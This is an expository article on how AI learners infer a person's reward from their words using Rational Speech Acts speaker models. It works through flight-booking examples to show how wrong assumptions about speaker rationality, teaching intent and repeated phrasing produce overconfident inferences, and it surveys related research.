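# Wrong speaker models when an AI infers a person's reward from what they say

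## How a learner infers a reward from someone's words

Reward inference from language means working out what a person wants from what they say. When a traveller asks for a flight, for example, an AI system (the learner) uses the request to estimate how much the traveller cares about price, airline or arrival time, so that it can later choose well for the same person without new instructions. The estimate depends on a speaker model, which is the probability the learner assigns to each utterance given what the speaker wants and the situation. Researchers took most of these models from the study of human conversation and adapted them to reward learning, largely between 2019 and 2022. The models tend to assume that speakers are more rational and more attentive to the learner than real people are, so a learner that relies on one can confidently infer the wrong reward.

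### Reward functions, and why words help to find them

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. The usual form is a weighted sum. Each option $a$ has a list of features $\phi(a)$, the person has a weight for each feature, and the reward is

$$R(a, w) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(a)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight on feature $k$. Suppose price and number of stops both run on a scale from 0 to 1, and a traveller puts a weight of −1 on price and −0.5 on stops. A flight with price 0.2 and stops 1 scores −0.7. A dearer nonstop flight with price 0.6 scores −0.6 and wins narrowly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe simulated air travellers in this way. Their flights have four features (departure time, duration, stops and cost), each traveller has a strong, weak or absent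 preference about each, and 624 different travellers result.

A designer could write down the reward's weights, but Milli and Dragan (2019) point out in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that designers easily get an objective wrong. This is why a line of research has the machine learn the objective from human behaviour instead. The best-known method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward that would explain a person's actions. A persistent difficulty is that many rewards explain the same action. If a traveller books a flight that is both the only JetBlue flight and the cheapest on the page, the booking fits a preference for JetBlue and a preference for low fares equally well.

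Words can break that tie. If "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" would identify the same flight, a person who asks for "the JetBlue flight" shows that the airline matters more to them than the price. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) built a flight-booking experiment around this observation. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), which had people advise mushroom foragers, adds a practical reason to learn from speech. People can use it immediately without technical training, and it can refer to things that aren't present, such as a poisonous mushroom the learner has yet to encounter.

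### What Grice meant by cooperation

To infer a reward from someone's words, a learner needs more than their dictionary meaning. In an example from Davies (2000), one person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other answers that they are going to the supermarket in five minutes. The answer doesn't mention milk, but any competent speaker of English understands that the milk has run out and that more is coming.

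In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) called such an unspoken conclusion an implicature. He explained it by listeners' expectation that speakers follow a cooperative principle, which is to contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. He divided the principle into four groups of maxims: Quantity (give as much information as the purpose needs, and no more), Quality (do not say what you believe is false or lack evidence for), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear, brief and orderly). Grice saw these as the conversational form of expectations people have in any joint work. If I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six. If I am baking and need sugar, I do not expect salt.

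Cooperation in Grice's sense requires little. He notes that two people who mend a car together share the aim of getting it running even if each plans to drive off and leave the other stranded. The cooperative principle also doesn't require a speaker to teach anyone anything beyond the business at hand. A traveller who says just enough to get the right flight booked satisfies all four maxims, but may have told the learner nothing about what to book next month. Reward inference therefore usually needs a speaker who reveals more than the principle requires.

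Grice stated the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, but he said the scheme needed widening to cover talk that directs other people's actions, such as a request for a flight. He listed four ways speakers fail a maxim: they break it quietly and so may mislead, openly decline to cooperate, face a clash between two maxims, or flout one so blatantly that the listener looks for a hidden point. He gave what he called a dull answer to why people follow the maxims, which is that they learn to as children and keep the habit. He wanted to show that following them is rational, but admitted he was not sure it could be done.

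### The Rational Speech Acts equations

Grice's account explains why a listener leans towards "the milk has run out", but not how confident the listener should be. The Rational Speech Acts framework (RSA) makes this reasoning quantitative. Goodman and Frank (2016) present the framework as three linked rules in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*.

The literal listener $L_0$ uses only the conventional meaning of the words:

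$$P_{L_0}(w \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](w)\,P(w)$$

Here $u$ is the utterance, $w$ is a possible state of the world, and $P(w)$ is the prior probability of that state, before anyone speaks. $[\![u]\!](w)$ equals 1 if $u$ is literally true in state $w$ and 0 if it is false. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so we compute the right-hand side for every state and divide each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The literal listener therefore rules out the states in which $u$ is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

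The speaker $S_1$ chooses words with that literal listener in mind:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,U(u,w)\big)}{\sum_{u'} \exp\big(\beta\,U(u',w)\big)}, \qquad U(u,w) = \ln P_{L_0}(w \mid u) - \mathrm{cost}(u)$$

$U(u,w)$ is the utility of saying $u$ when the truth is $w$. It rises with the probability that the literal listener assigns to the truth after hearing $u$, and falls with the effort of saying it. The sum runs over the alternatives $u'$, which are all the utterances the speaker could have used, including $u$. The rationality parameter $\beta$ (α in many papers) sets how reliably the speaker picks the most useful utterance. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, explains that when $\beta$ is zero the speaker talks at random, and as it grows without limit the speaker always takes the best option. She also matches the requirement of literal truth to the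 maxim of Quality, the informativeness term to Quantity, and the effort term to part of Manner.

The pragmatic listener $L_1$ runs the speaker's rule backwards by Bayes' theorem:

$$P_{L_1}(w \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

A state gains probability to the extent that a speaker in that state would have been likely to say $u$.

Degen works through a case with four cookies. Alex has eaten none, one, two, three or four of them, each equally likely beforehand, and the speaker can say that Alex ate all, some or none. "Some" is literally true of one to four cookies, so the literal listener gives each of those states 0.25. With β at 1 and no costs, a speaker who knows that Alex ate all four says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2, while a speaker who knows that Alex ate two has to say "some". With those figures in the last equation, the probability that Alex ate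 all four, after "some", falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, so the listener is more confident, though not certain, that Alex ate some but not all of the cookies.

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), which studies how people understand alerts under time pressure, still uses RSA as the formal account of how a listener recovers what a speaker means. Psychologists, however, have mostly used RSA to predict how people interpret speech, and Goodman and Frank say that the model's speaker captures what listeners assume about speakers, which is "perhaps optimistic". They treat how rational speakers really are as a separate question, and cite a large body of evidence that people talk egocentrically and make errors. If listeners are optimistic, a good model of them should include an optimistic speaker. But an AI that will spend someone's money based on what it infers from their words needs an accurate model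 of how that person speaks.

### From world states to reward weights

To turn RSA into a method for learning what people want, Sumers and colleagues keep its structure and change what $w$ stands for. It no longer means a state of the world such as the number of missing cookies. It means the speaker's reward weights:

$$P_{L_1}(w \mid u, s) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid w, s)\,P(w)$$

The new symbol $s$ stands for the situation, such as the flights on the screen. $P(w)$ is now the learner's belief, before the person spoke, about what the person wants. After updating that belief, the learner can choose from a new set of options by taking the one with the highest expected reward, averaged over the weights it still considers possible.

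In a minimal example, one flight on the screen is both the only JetBlue flight and the cheapest. The learner considers it equally likely that the traveller values the airline (reward A) or the price (reward B). The traveller wants this flight either way and will say "the JetBlue one" or "the cheap one". The phrase that names the valued feature has a utility 0.5 higher than the other, and β is 3.

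For a literal listener both phrases point to the same flight, and neither is false under either reward. Nothing gets crossed out, and the probability of A stays at 0.5. The pragmatic listener first asks how often each kind of traveller would say "the JetBlue one":

$$P(\text{JetBlue} \mid A) = \frac{e^{3 \times 0.5}}{e^{3 \times 0.5} + e^{0}} = \frac{4.48}{5.48} \approx 0.82, \qquad P(\text{JetBlue} \mid B) = \frac{1}{5.48} \approx 0.18$$

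Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(A \mid \text{JetBlue}) = \frac{0.82 \times 0.5}{0.82 \times 0.5 + 0.18 \times 0.5} \approx 0.82$$

The learner multiplies its prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the utterance is under one reward than under the other. Here the ratio is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.48. If the prior probability of A had been only 20%, the odds would have risen from 0.25 to 1.12, and the probability of A to 0.53.

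This difference affects which flight the learner books next. Suppose JetBlue is now expensive, a rival is cheap, and a flight is worth 1 to the traveller if it has the feature they value and 0 otherwise. The pragmatic learner expects 0.82 from JetBlue and 0.18 from the rival, so it books JetBlue. The literal learner expects the same value from both, so it has no reason to prefer either.

The standard utility would give a gap of zero, not 0.5, because the literal listener gives A the same probability after either phrase, which makes the informativeness term identical for both. The 0.5 reflects an extra assumption that people like to name the feature they care about. Lin and colleagues get such a preference by adding a second component to their speaker, trained on real utterances, that describes the reward directly. Sumers and colleagues get it by including the rewards the listener will earn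 later in the speaker's utility. The size of the gap is also hard to separate from β, because only their product enters the exponent. A β of 1 with a gap of 1.5 gives the same 0.82.

### Six assumptions about the speaker

The step from 0.5 to 0.82 has drawn on six assumptions about the traveller.

1. Reliability. With β at 3 the traveller finds the fitting phrase 82 times in 100. A distracted traveller who says whatever comes first has a β closer to zero, and the words then say little about the reward.
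2. Teaching intent. The traveller chooses words partly so that the learner will come to know the reward. Someone who merely wants to point at a flight has no reason to prefer one phrase to the other.
3. Scope. The words are meant to hold beyond the present booking. A traveller can be perfectly willing to explain and still mean only "JetBlue today, because it leaves from the nearer terminal".
4. Alternatives. The traveller weighed exactly these two phrases. If the website labels every flight by airline and describing one by its price never crossed the traveller's mind, then "the JetBlue one" was the only phrase in play and is no evidence for A. Degen notes that an RSA model always contains an explicitly defined set of utterances, which means that somebody has to choose it.
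5. Shared meaning. Traveller and learner understand "cheap" alike, whether as the lowest fare or as the lowest total after baggage fees. Sumers and colleagues say that most RSA models, their own among them, take such agreement for granted.
6. Honest aims. The traveller wants the learner to hold a true picture of the reward. An employee whose firm audits travel costs might say "the cheap one" while choosing the flight for the JetBlue miles.

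The learner also assumes that A and B are the only candidates and that they start out equally likely. These assumptions about what people want can also be wrong, but correcting them doesn't change the learner's model of how people talk.

### Misspecification

A speaker model is misspecified when the probabilities it assigns to utterances differ from the speaker's actual probabilities of saying them. Sumers and colleagues say that if a listener's model of the speaker is wrong, the listener's inferences will be wrong.

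A learner can also be wrong by bad luck, even when its speaker model is correct. If the flight model is correct, 82% of travellers who say "the JetBlue one" value the airline and 18% value the price. The learner will misjudge that 18%, but its confidence is still what the evidence supports. The experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows how large this uncertainty can be. Their simulated travellers always choose the flight with the highest reward, and their "Bayesian Assistant", a program that updates by Bayes' theorem, interprets each choice on that assumption, so its model of the traveller is correct. It picks the traveller's preferred flight out of three 58% of the time after one round of feedback and 81% after five.

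When the speaker model is wrong, the learner's confidence can stop matching how often it is right. If travellers choose between the two phrases by tossing a coin, half of those who say "the JetBlue one" value the price, but the learner still reports 0.82. The error comes from using the wrong likelihood ratio. In the coin-toss case the true ratio is 1 and the learner uses 4.48, so it concludes too much. If real travellers almost never named a feature they did not care about, the true ratio might be 20, and the same learner would conclude too little. A true ratio below 1 is worse, because the learner then counts the words in favour of A when they are evidence against it. A model that underestimates how often people say "please" does no harm if everyone says it equally often, because the ratio is unaffected.

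People turned to having AI systems learn objectives because writing objectives down was hard. Milli and Dragan conclude that this may have replaced that problem with one at least as hard, "human specification", the task of writing down how people behave.

### Written-out and implicit speaker models

In the models so far, the assumptions are explicit, so a researcher can find β, question it and change it. That becomes harder as trained components replace the written terms. Lin and colleagues write out the speaker's equation but fill its terms with neural networks trained on people's utterances, and take the alternatives from short phrases in the training data. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) goes further and puts a language model's probabilities into the RSA speaker's formula, with 32 candidate utterances to choose among. *PragReST* (2026) drops the formula. It trains a language model to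 interpret a remark by comparing it with what the speaker would probably have said had they meant something else, so the speaker model exists only in how the language model has learned to reason.

An ordinary chatbot that books a flight after hearing "the JetBlue one" may have had no such training, but it still needs some assumptions about how people talk. Any system that changes its estimate of the reward after an utterance behaves as if it had used a likelihood ratio, and an observer can in principle recover that ratio by comparing the system's odds before and after the utterance. The ratio may not be sensible, and it may change over time.

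There is evidence that the hidden assumptions are biased in the same direction as the written ones. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of language models of the GPT-4o generation with a large dataset of human decisions. The models' implicit picture of people matched how we expect others to act, but not how they actually act. The study concerns choices in general rather than choices of words, so it bears on speaker models only by analogy. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that, without special training, language models often make the cruder assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option. Strictly, this is a hidden prior about what people want, and in the flight example it would push the learner towards reward B whatever the traveller said.

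Training can replace such defaults with something closer to proper updating. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B, a small and now old model, chose the right flight 37% of the time after both one and five rounds of feedback, barely above chance. After training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, it reached 76% in the fifth round. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used linear probes, simple read-outs fitted to a network's internal activity, to recover the trained model's beliefs about the traveller's preferences from its middle layers. These beliefs were close to those that Bayes' theorem prescribes. When the researchers altered them, the model's recommendations changed only partly to match.

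Probes can therefore reveal part of a network's implicit model of a user. They recover the network's estimate of the traveller's preferences, but not the assumptions about how travellers behave that it uses to infer those preferences from the evidence. The check also needed a correct answer to compare against, which the flight task supplies only because its travellers are simulated and choose by a known rule, whereas we have no such rule for real speakers.

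## Speakers less reliable than the model assumes

A learner that moves from 0.5 to 0.82 after one request does not depend heavily on its speaker model. But each "the JetBlue one" multiplies the odds of reward A (that the traveller values the airline) by $e^{0.5\beta}$. After $n$ such requests the odds have been multiplied by $e^{0.5\beta n}$, so an error in β compounds with each repetition.

Suppose the learner assumes β is 3, but the traveller's real β is 0.5, so the traveller picks the fitting phrase only 56% of the time. After five mentions of JetBlue, the learner's odds are about 1,800 to 1 (99.9%), but the correct odds are 3.5 to 1 (78%).

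### Twenty requests from a careless traveller

Five identical requests would be an unusual run from someone this careless, so a mixed run is a fairer test. Take a traveller who cares only about price (reward B), has a β of 0.5, and makes 20 requests, choosing the phrase afresh each time. The probability of "the JetBlue one" is $1/(1+e^{0.25})$, or about 0.438. If $k$ of the 20 requests name JetBlue, the learner that assumes a β of 3 ends with these odds for the wrong reward:

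$$\exp\big(1.5\,[k-(20-k)]\big) = \exp\big(3(k-10)\big)$$

At $k = 11$ the odds are $e^3$, about 20 to 1, so a bare majority of 11 to 9 is enough to make the learner 95% sure. The chance of that or worse is

$$P(k \ge 11) = \sum_{k=11}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\,0.438^{k}\,0.562^{20-k} \approx 0.215$$

In another 63% of runs the learner ends at least 95% sure of the right reward, and in the remaining 15% the phrases tie. So when this learner is at least 95% sure, it is wrong about one time in four. A learner with the correct β would give the airline a probability of only 62% after an 11 to 9 split. It would need 16 mentions of JetBlue out of 20 to reach 95%, which happens in about one run in a thousand.

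Both learners favour whichever phrase they have heard more often, so they would make the same bookings if they could choose only the JetBlue flight or the cheap one. As before, each of these flights is worth 1 if it has the feature the traveller wants and 0 if it doesn't. Their bookings can differ if there is also a third flight worth 0.7 to either kind of traveller. After the 11 to 9 split, the learner with the correct β expects 0.62 from JetBlue and books the third flight. The overconfident learner expects 0.95 from JetBlue and books it, but gets an average of 0.62 over many such travellers. It would also expect to gain little from asking the traveller a question first.

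### What unlimited data would do

More requests would eventually correct this learner. The price-lover still says "the cheap one" slightly more often than not, so each request moves the log odds towards the truth by 0.19 on average. Over 20 requests that adds up to 3.7, which is less than the standard deviation of 6.7 from chance variation. It takes more than 300 requests for the risk of being 95% sure of the wrong reward to drop below 1%, and few people book that many flights through one assistant.

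Other errors don't wash out at all. The statistician Robert Berk described in 1966 where a Bayesian learner with a wrong model ends up. As independent observations accumulate, its belief settles on the candidate whose predictions lie closest to the real behaviour. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q_R) = \sum_u p(u)\,\ln\frac{p(u)}{q_R(u)}$$

Here $p(u)$ is the probability that the speaker actually says $u$, and $q_R(u)$ is the probability the model gives $u$ under reward $R$. The divergence is zero when the two agree everywhere. The learner finds the candidate that predicts the behaviour exactly, if there is one. Otherwise it picks the closest candidate, which may not be the true one.

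The careless price-lover's behaviour has a divergence of 0.17 from the predictions for reward B and 0.36 from those for reward A, so the closest candidate is the true one. But if a price-lover habitually refers to flights by airline and says "the JetBlue one" 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.13 from the predictions for A and 0.43 from those for B, and the learner converges on the wrong reward. A typical run of 20 requests, with 12 for JetBlue and 8 for the cheap flight, already gives odds of 400 to 1 for A. Lowering the assumed β to 0.5, or softening every update by the same factor, only slows the convergence. The odds after those 20 requests are then 2.7 to 1 for the wrong reward, and they continue to grow. Correcting this requires a model in which people who care about price may also name airlines.

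### One choice, counted many times

So far the traveller has chosen words afresh each time, but people often reuse a phrase that got them the right flight before. A saved search can even repeat the phrase without the traveller thinking about it.

In the extreme case, a traveller with a β of 0.5 chooses a phrase once and then sticks to it. Only the first choice is evidence, so if the phrase is "the JetBlue one", the odds that the traveller values the airline should stay at 1.28 to 1 however often the learner hears it. A learner that treats every request as independent becomes overconfident even if its β is right. It is over 95% sure after 12 requests, and its odds reach 148 to 1 after 20. Since 44% of price-lovers start with "the JetBlue one", the learner ends up over 99% sure that those 44% value the airline. That is twice the failure rate in the earlier example, where the learner's β was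 wrong by a factor of six but it heard 20 separate choices. A learner that makes both mistakes, assuming a β of 3 and independence, passes 95% on the second request.

The error is smaller when the habit is weaker. If the traveller reconsiders the wording about one time in five, 20 requests contain about five real choices, and the learner counts each roughly four times. More data doesn't help, because new requests repeat earlier choices at the same rate. A learner that accounted for the habit would give little weight to the tenth "the JetBlue one" in a row and much more to a change of phrase, which the traveller must have chosen.

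### General results on wrong models of people

Most of the theory about such errors comes from inverse reinforcement learning, so it concerns actions. Much of it also applies to words, because the field's standard model of action, called Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational, is the RSA speaker's rule with the value of an action in place of the utility of an utterance. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, list language among the kinds of feedback that researchers interpret this way. Unlike an action, which has value through its effects on the world, an utterance has value through its effect on a listener, so a speaker model can also be wrong about what the speaker expects the listener to do.

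Ghosal and colleagues asked whether it is worse to overestimate β or to underestimate it. They simulated people navigating small grids where the colour of a cell determines its reward, and compared a learner that always assumed a β of 1 with one that first estimated β from tasks with known rewards. The fixed assumption made inferences much worse when the simulated people were noisier than a β of 1 implies, but did little harm when they were more reliable.

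The proof of this asymmetry has two cases. If a person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices at every assumed β. If they make one, its probability under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the flight example, the probability under the true reward that a price-lover mistakenly says "the JetBlue one" is 0.44 at β = 0.5, 0.18 at β = 3, and 0.007 at β = 10. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a low β when there is no good estimate.

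That advice suits a learner with no strong prior beliefs. Suppose the learner starts at 9 to 1 in favour of price, and a reliable traveller with a β of 3 asks for JetBlue five times. The correct odds are then 200 to 1 for the airline, but a learner that assumes a β of 0.5 still gives price a 72% probability and keeps booking cheap flights. Underrating β is the safer error only if the prior is reasonable or the learner can wait for more evidence.

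Estimating β is better than guessing it, but it doesn't fix every fault. In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β improved inference from demonstrations, which people gave using deliberately slippery controls. It did not worsen inference from simple comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The same person can need a different β for each kind of feedback, which is a reason not to estimate a speaker's β from their clicks. In simulations, fitting β did not help when people were systematically over-optimistic. The airline habit is this kind of fault, because it changes which phrase the traveller favours.

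Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), worked out which errors a learner can tolerate if it has unlimited data. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality and has only β wrong still ranks all courses of action correctly, but it gets the scale of the rewards wrong, because doubling β changes behaviour just as doubling every reward does. If the flight learner could also estimate the size of the utility gap, it would put the careless traveller's gap at 0.08 instead of 0.5 and conclude that the traveller barely cares.

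The same learner tolerates a wider range of errors if it only needs to identify the best course of action. It succeeds whenever the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The traveller with the airline habit doesn't meet this condition. A learner that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error. Skalse and Abate also show that Boltzmann rationality and many other models fail if the learner is wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future or about how actions change the world. In speech, the closest counterparts are probably how many future bookings the speaker means a remark to cover and how the speaker expects the listener to interpret it. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so its results don't rule out the false confidence that errors in β cause in the first 20 requests.

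Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with systematic biases such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and loss aversion. They measured the learner's log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A learner that treated these people as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. The flight learner fails in the same way. Over 20 requests from the careless traveller, its average log loss is 1.30, compared with 0.69 for a learner that keeps its prior and 0.56 for one with the correct β.

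Chan and colleagues also found that a learner often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it assumed the wrong strength. A biased person can reveal more than a rational one if the learner models them correctly. In the study's driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four candidate rewards, so the learner gained almost no information about the reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead would sometimes swerve off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and the learner recovered about half of the missing information.

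Noise in a speaker's choices can also help the learner infer how strong a preference is. A perfectly reliable traveller who slightly prefers JetBlue says "the JetBlue one" every time, and so does one who cares only about the airline. A noisier traveller sometimes uses other phrases, and how often depends on the strength of the preference. But to infer the strength from that frequency, the learner has to know β, the speaker's reliability.

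Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a nearly correct model of people can still lead to badly wrong rewards. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, and any assumed model, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in KL divergence, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two rewards in the reward space, so it can be arbitrarily large if the space is unbounded. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. In one example, people with an extreme reward are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to act within a tiny interval around the observed action.

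Speakers choose among separate phrases, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but rare phrases create a smaller version of the problem. A speaker model can predict most remarks well and still misinterpret a rare but informative one. Suppose the model gives "the usual" a probability of 1 in 1,000 under both rewards, while price-lovers really say it 1 time in 100. The KL divergence for price-lovers is only 0.014, a twelfth of the divergence that the β error produced. But when the traveller says "the usual", the learner leaves the odds between the two rewards unchanged, although it should multiply them by ten in favour of price-lover.

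Hong and colleagues think their construction is unlikely in practice and give a condition that rules it out. The logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in the reward weights, meaning it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as a weight rises, it must not become more likely again as the weight rises further. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most $2/c$ times the average KL divergence between the person and the model, so improving the model lowers this bound.

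The researchers tested this on grids and on a spacecraft-landing game. Ten people played the game and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers moved the learner's model step by step from near-perfect play to an imitation of these players, the error in the inferred reward fell, with no sudden failures.

An RSA-style speaker who scores each phrase by a weighted sum of features meets the concavity part of the condition, but the curvature may be small. When phrases barely differ in the features they mention, $c$ is close to zero and the bound guarantees almost nothing. Sarcasm violates the condition because "great, a 5 a.m. flight" is likely from people who love early flights and from people who hate them, but less likely from anyone in between. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound where its condition fails could lead to catastrophic errors that nobody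 notices.

### How rational language models take people to be

A language model has no explicit β, so the best evidence about its assumptions comes from asking it to predict what people will do. Liu and colleagues did this with Choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 problems in which people choose between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which gamble a participant would take in 9,831 of these problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

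When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they mostly predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, while people's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with it. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was only 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were erratic, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to people's real choices.

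The pattern held when Liu and colleagues also asked for the proportion of people who would take each gamble, though the correlations with expected value dropped slightly. A forecast about a single participant should arguably name the likelier option every time, even if people split 60 to 40, which would make it look more rational than the crowd. That explanation doesn't apply to forecasts of proportions.

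They then tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences, which is closer to what a learner does. The models compared 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with a rational model's ranking and at 0.97 with people's ranking in an earlier psychology experiment. If a language model overestimates how rational people are, as people themselves do, its inferences will seem sensible to anyone who checks them by intuition, so human approval is a poor test of whether it understands speakers.

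The models in that study date from 2024. Newer models often choose more rationally themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains by default. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that reasoning models and conversational models form two distinct groups in how they choose between gambles. In the data from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 accepted 99% of gambles worth more than the sure alternative and 3% of those worth less. The older GPT-4o mini accepted 83% and 54%, respectively.

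*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), however, tested shopping decisions by giving 12 models, including GPT 5.4, a choice between standard and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt framed the purchase as an indulgence, and reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect. In any case, a model that chooses rationally can still correctly predict that others won't.

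Newer models have improved less clearly at predicting people, which is the more relevant evidence here. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) had 45 models predict how groups of people answer questions from 20 datasets, including Choices13k. The best model scored 41 on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally common and 100 is perfect, and extra reasoning did not raise scores. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 imitated computer users less well than its smallest version did, and that extended reasoning did not help GPT-5. It suggests that larger models may produce idealised, overly rational users.

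In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The more sophisticated a player thinks the others are, the lower the number they should pick. Against a group described as undergraduates, the models' average guesses ranged from 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22 for the two GPT-4o models, while real undergraduates had averaged 36.7. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models see opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. But the size of the error varies a great deal, since 22 is the best reply to an average of about 33, which is close to the real 36.7, while 2.8 makes sense only if the others average about 4.

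*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models. It tested 20 systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on economic games and personality surveys. General-purpose models predicted the average response fairly well but underestimated how much people differ. A speaker model with too high a β has the same fault, since it predicts that people in the same situation will say much the same thing. The comparison is imperfect because responses can vary through differing preferences as well as unreliable choices, and a learner with only a few requests from each person may not be able to tell these apart. Training on varied behavioural data improved both the predictions for individuals and the predicted spread of responses, so the fault is at least partly correctable. None of these studies asked a model to predict how people word a request.

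## Speakers who are not trying to teach the learner

The learner's figure of 0.82 after "the JetBlue one" depends on the traveller wanting to reveal what they value. A traveller who only wants this flight booked has no reason to prefer either of the two phrases, so even a perfectly careful traveller can mislead the learner.

Milli and Dragan call someone who just pursues the goal a literal human, and someone who acts to teach the learner the goal a pedagogic human. A learner often can't tell which kind it is dealing with. Milli and Dragan ask whether it is worse to mistake a pedagogic human for a literal one or the reverse.

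### Four pairings of person and learner

In their illustration, a learner watches someone walk to a destination. The learner knows that the pavement is fine to walk on and has to infer whether the grass is too. If the grass is fine, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show the learner that it is fine. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

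Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely and the person takes the pavement. A literal learner assumes a literal human and raises the probability that the grass is off limits to 2/3. A pedagogic learner (called pragmatic in other papers) assumes a pedagogic human and becomes certain that the grass is off limits, because a teacher would have crossed it if that were fine. The pedagogic learner is overconfident if the person was just walking, while the literal learner's 2/3 is too low if the person was teaching.

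Write $U(H,R)$ for the payoff that a person $H$ and a learner $R$ share, such as the accuracy of the learner's inference or the value of its later choices to the person. With 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic, Milli and Dragan prove that

$$U(H_0,R_1) \;\le\; U(H_0,R_0) \;\le\; U(H_1,R_0) \;\le\; U(H_1,R_1)$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality, from right to left:

1. The pedagogic learner is by definition the best response to the pedagogic human, so the literal learner can't do better with that person.
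2. The pedagogic human chooses actions with the literal learner in mind, and so does at least as well with it as the literal human does.
3. The literal learner is the best response to the literal human, so the pedagogic learner can't do better with that person.

The proof requires the learner to respond optimally, but it only requires the person to do no worse by teaching than by not teaching, so the person can still be quite irrational. It doesn't depend on the details of the task, so the ranking holds in every game where the person and learner share a payoff.

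In the flight example, suppose the next booking again offers an expensive JetBlue flight, a cheap rival and a third flight worth 0.7 to either kind of traveller. After "the JetBlue one", the pedagogic learner books JetBlue, while the literal learner still gives each kind of traveller a probability of 0.5 and books the third flight.

| | Traveller who teaches | Traveller who tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
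| Pedagogic learner | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Literal learner | 0.70 | 0.70 |

### How likely a teacher has to be

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal learner is more robust, meaning that a literal learner with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pedagogic learner with a literal human. The table gives 0.70 for the first pair and 0.50 for the second. But the pairs differ in the human as well as the learner, and a learner can't choose which kind of human it meets. With either kind, the learner that models the human correctly does at least as well as the other learner, so the better choice depends on how common pedagogic humans are.

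Let $a$ be the gain from reading a teacher as a teacher, $U(H_1,R_1)-U(H_1,R_0)$, and let $b$ be the loss from reading a non-teacher as one, $U(H_0,R_0)-U(H_0,R_1)$. If the person is a teacher with probability $p$, the pedagogic reading pays when $pa > (1-p)b$, which means

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

In the table, $a$ is 0.12 and $b$ is 0.20, so the pedagogic reading does better than the literal one if more than about 63% of travellers teach. If the third flight is worth 0.8, the threshold rises to 94%. If there is no third flight, the literal learner guesses between the other two and gets 0.5 from either traveller. The loss $b$ is then zero, and the pedagogic reading does better however few travellers teach.

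The theorem guarantees that $a$ and $b$ are not negative, but it doesn't limit their ratio, so it can't determine which learner to build in general. A designer who cares only about the worst case can still use it to choose the literal learner, because the literal learner's worst payoff, $U(H_0,R_0)$, is never lower than the pedagogic learner's, $U(H_0,R_1)$.

### Demonstrations by 60 people

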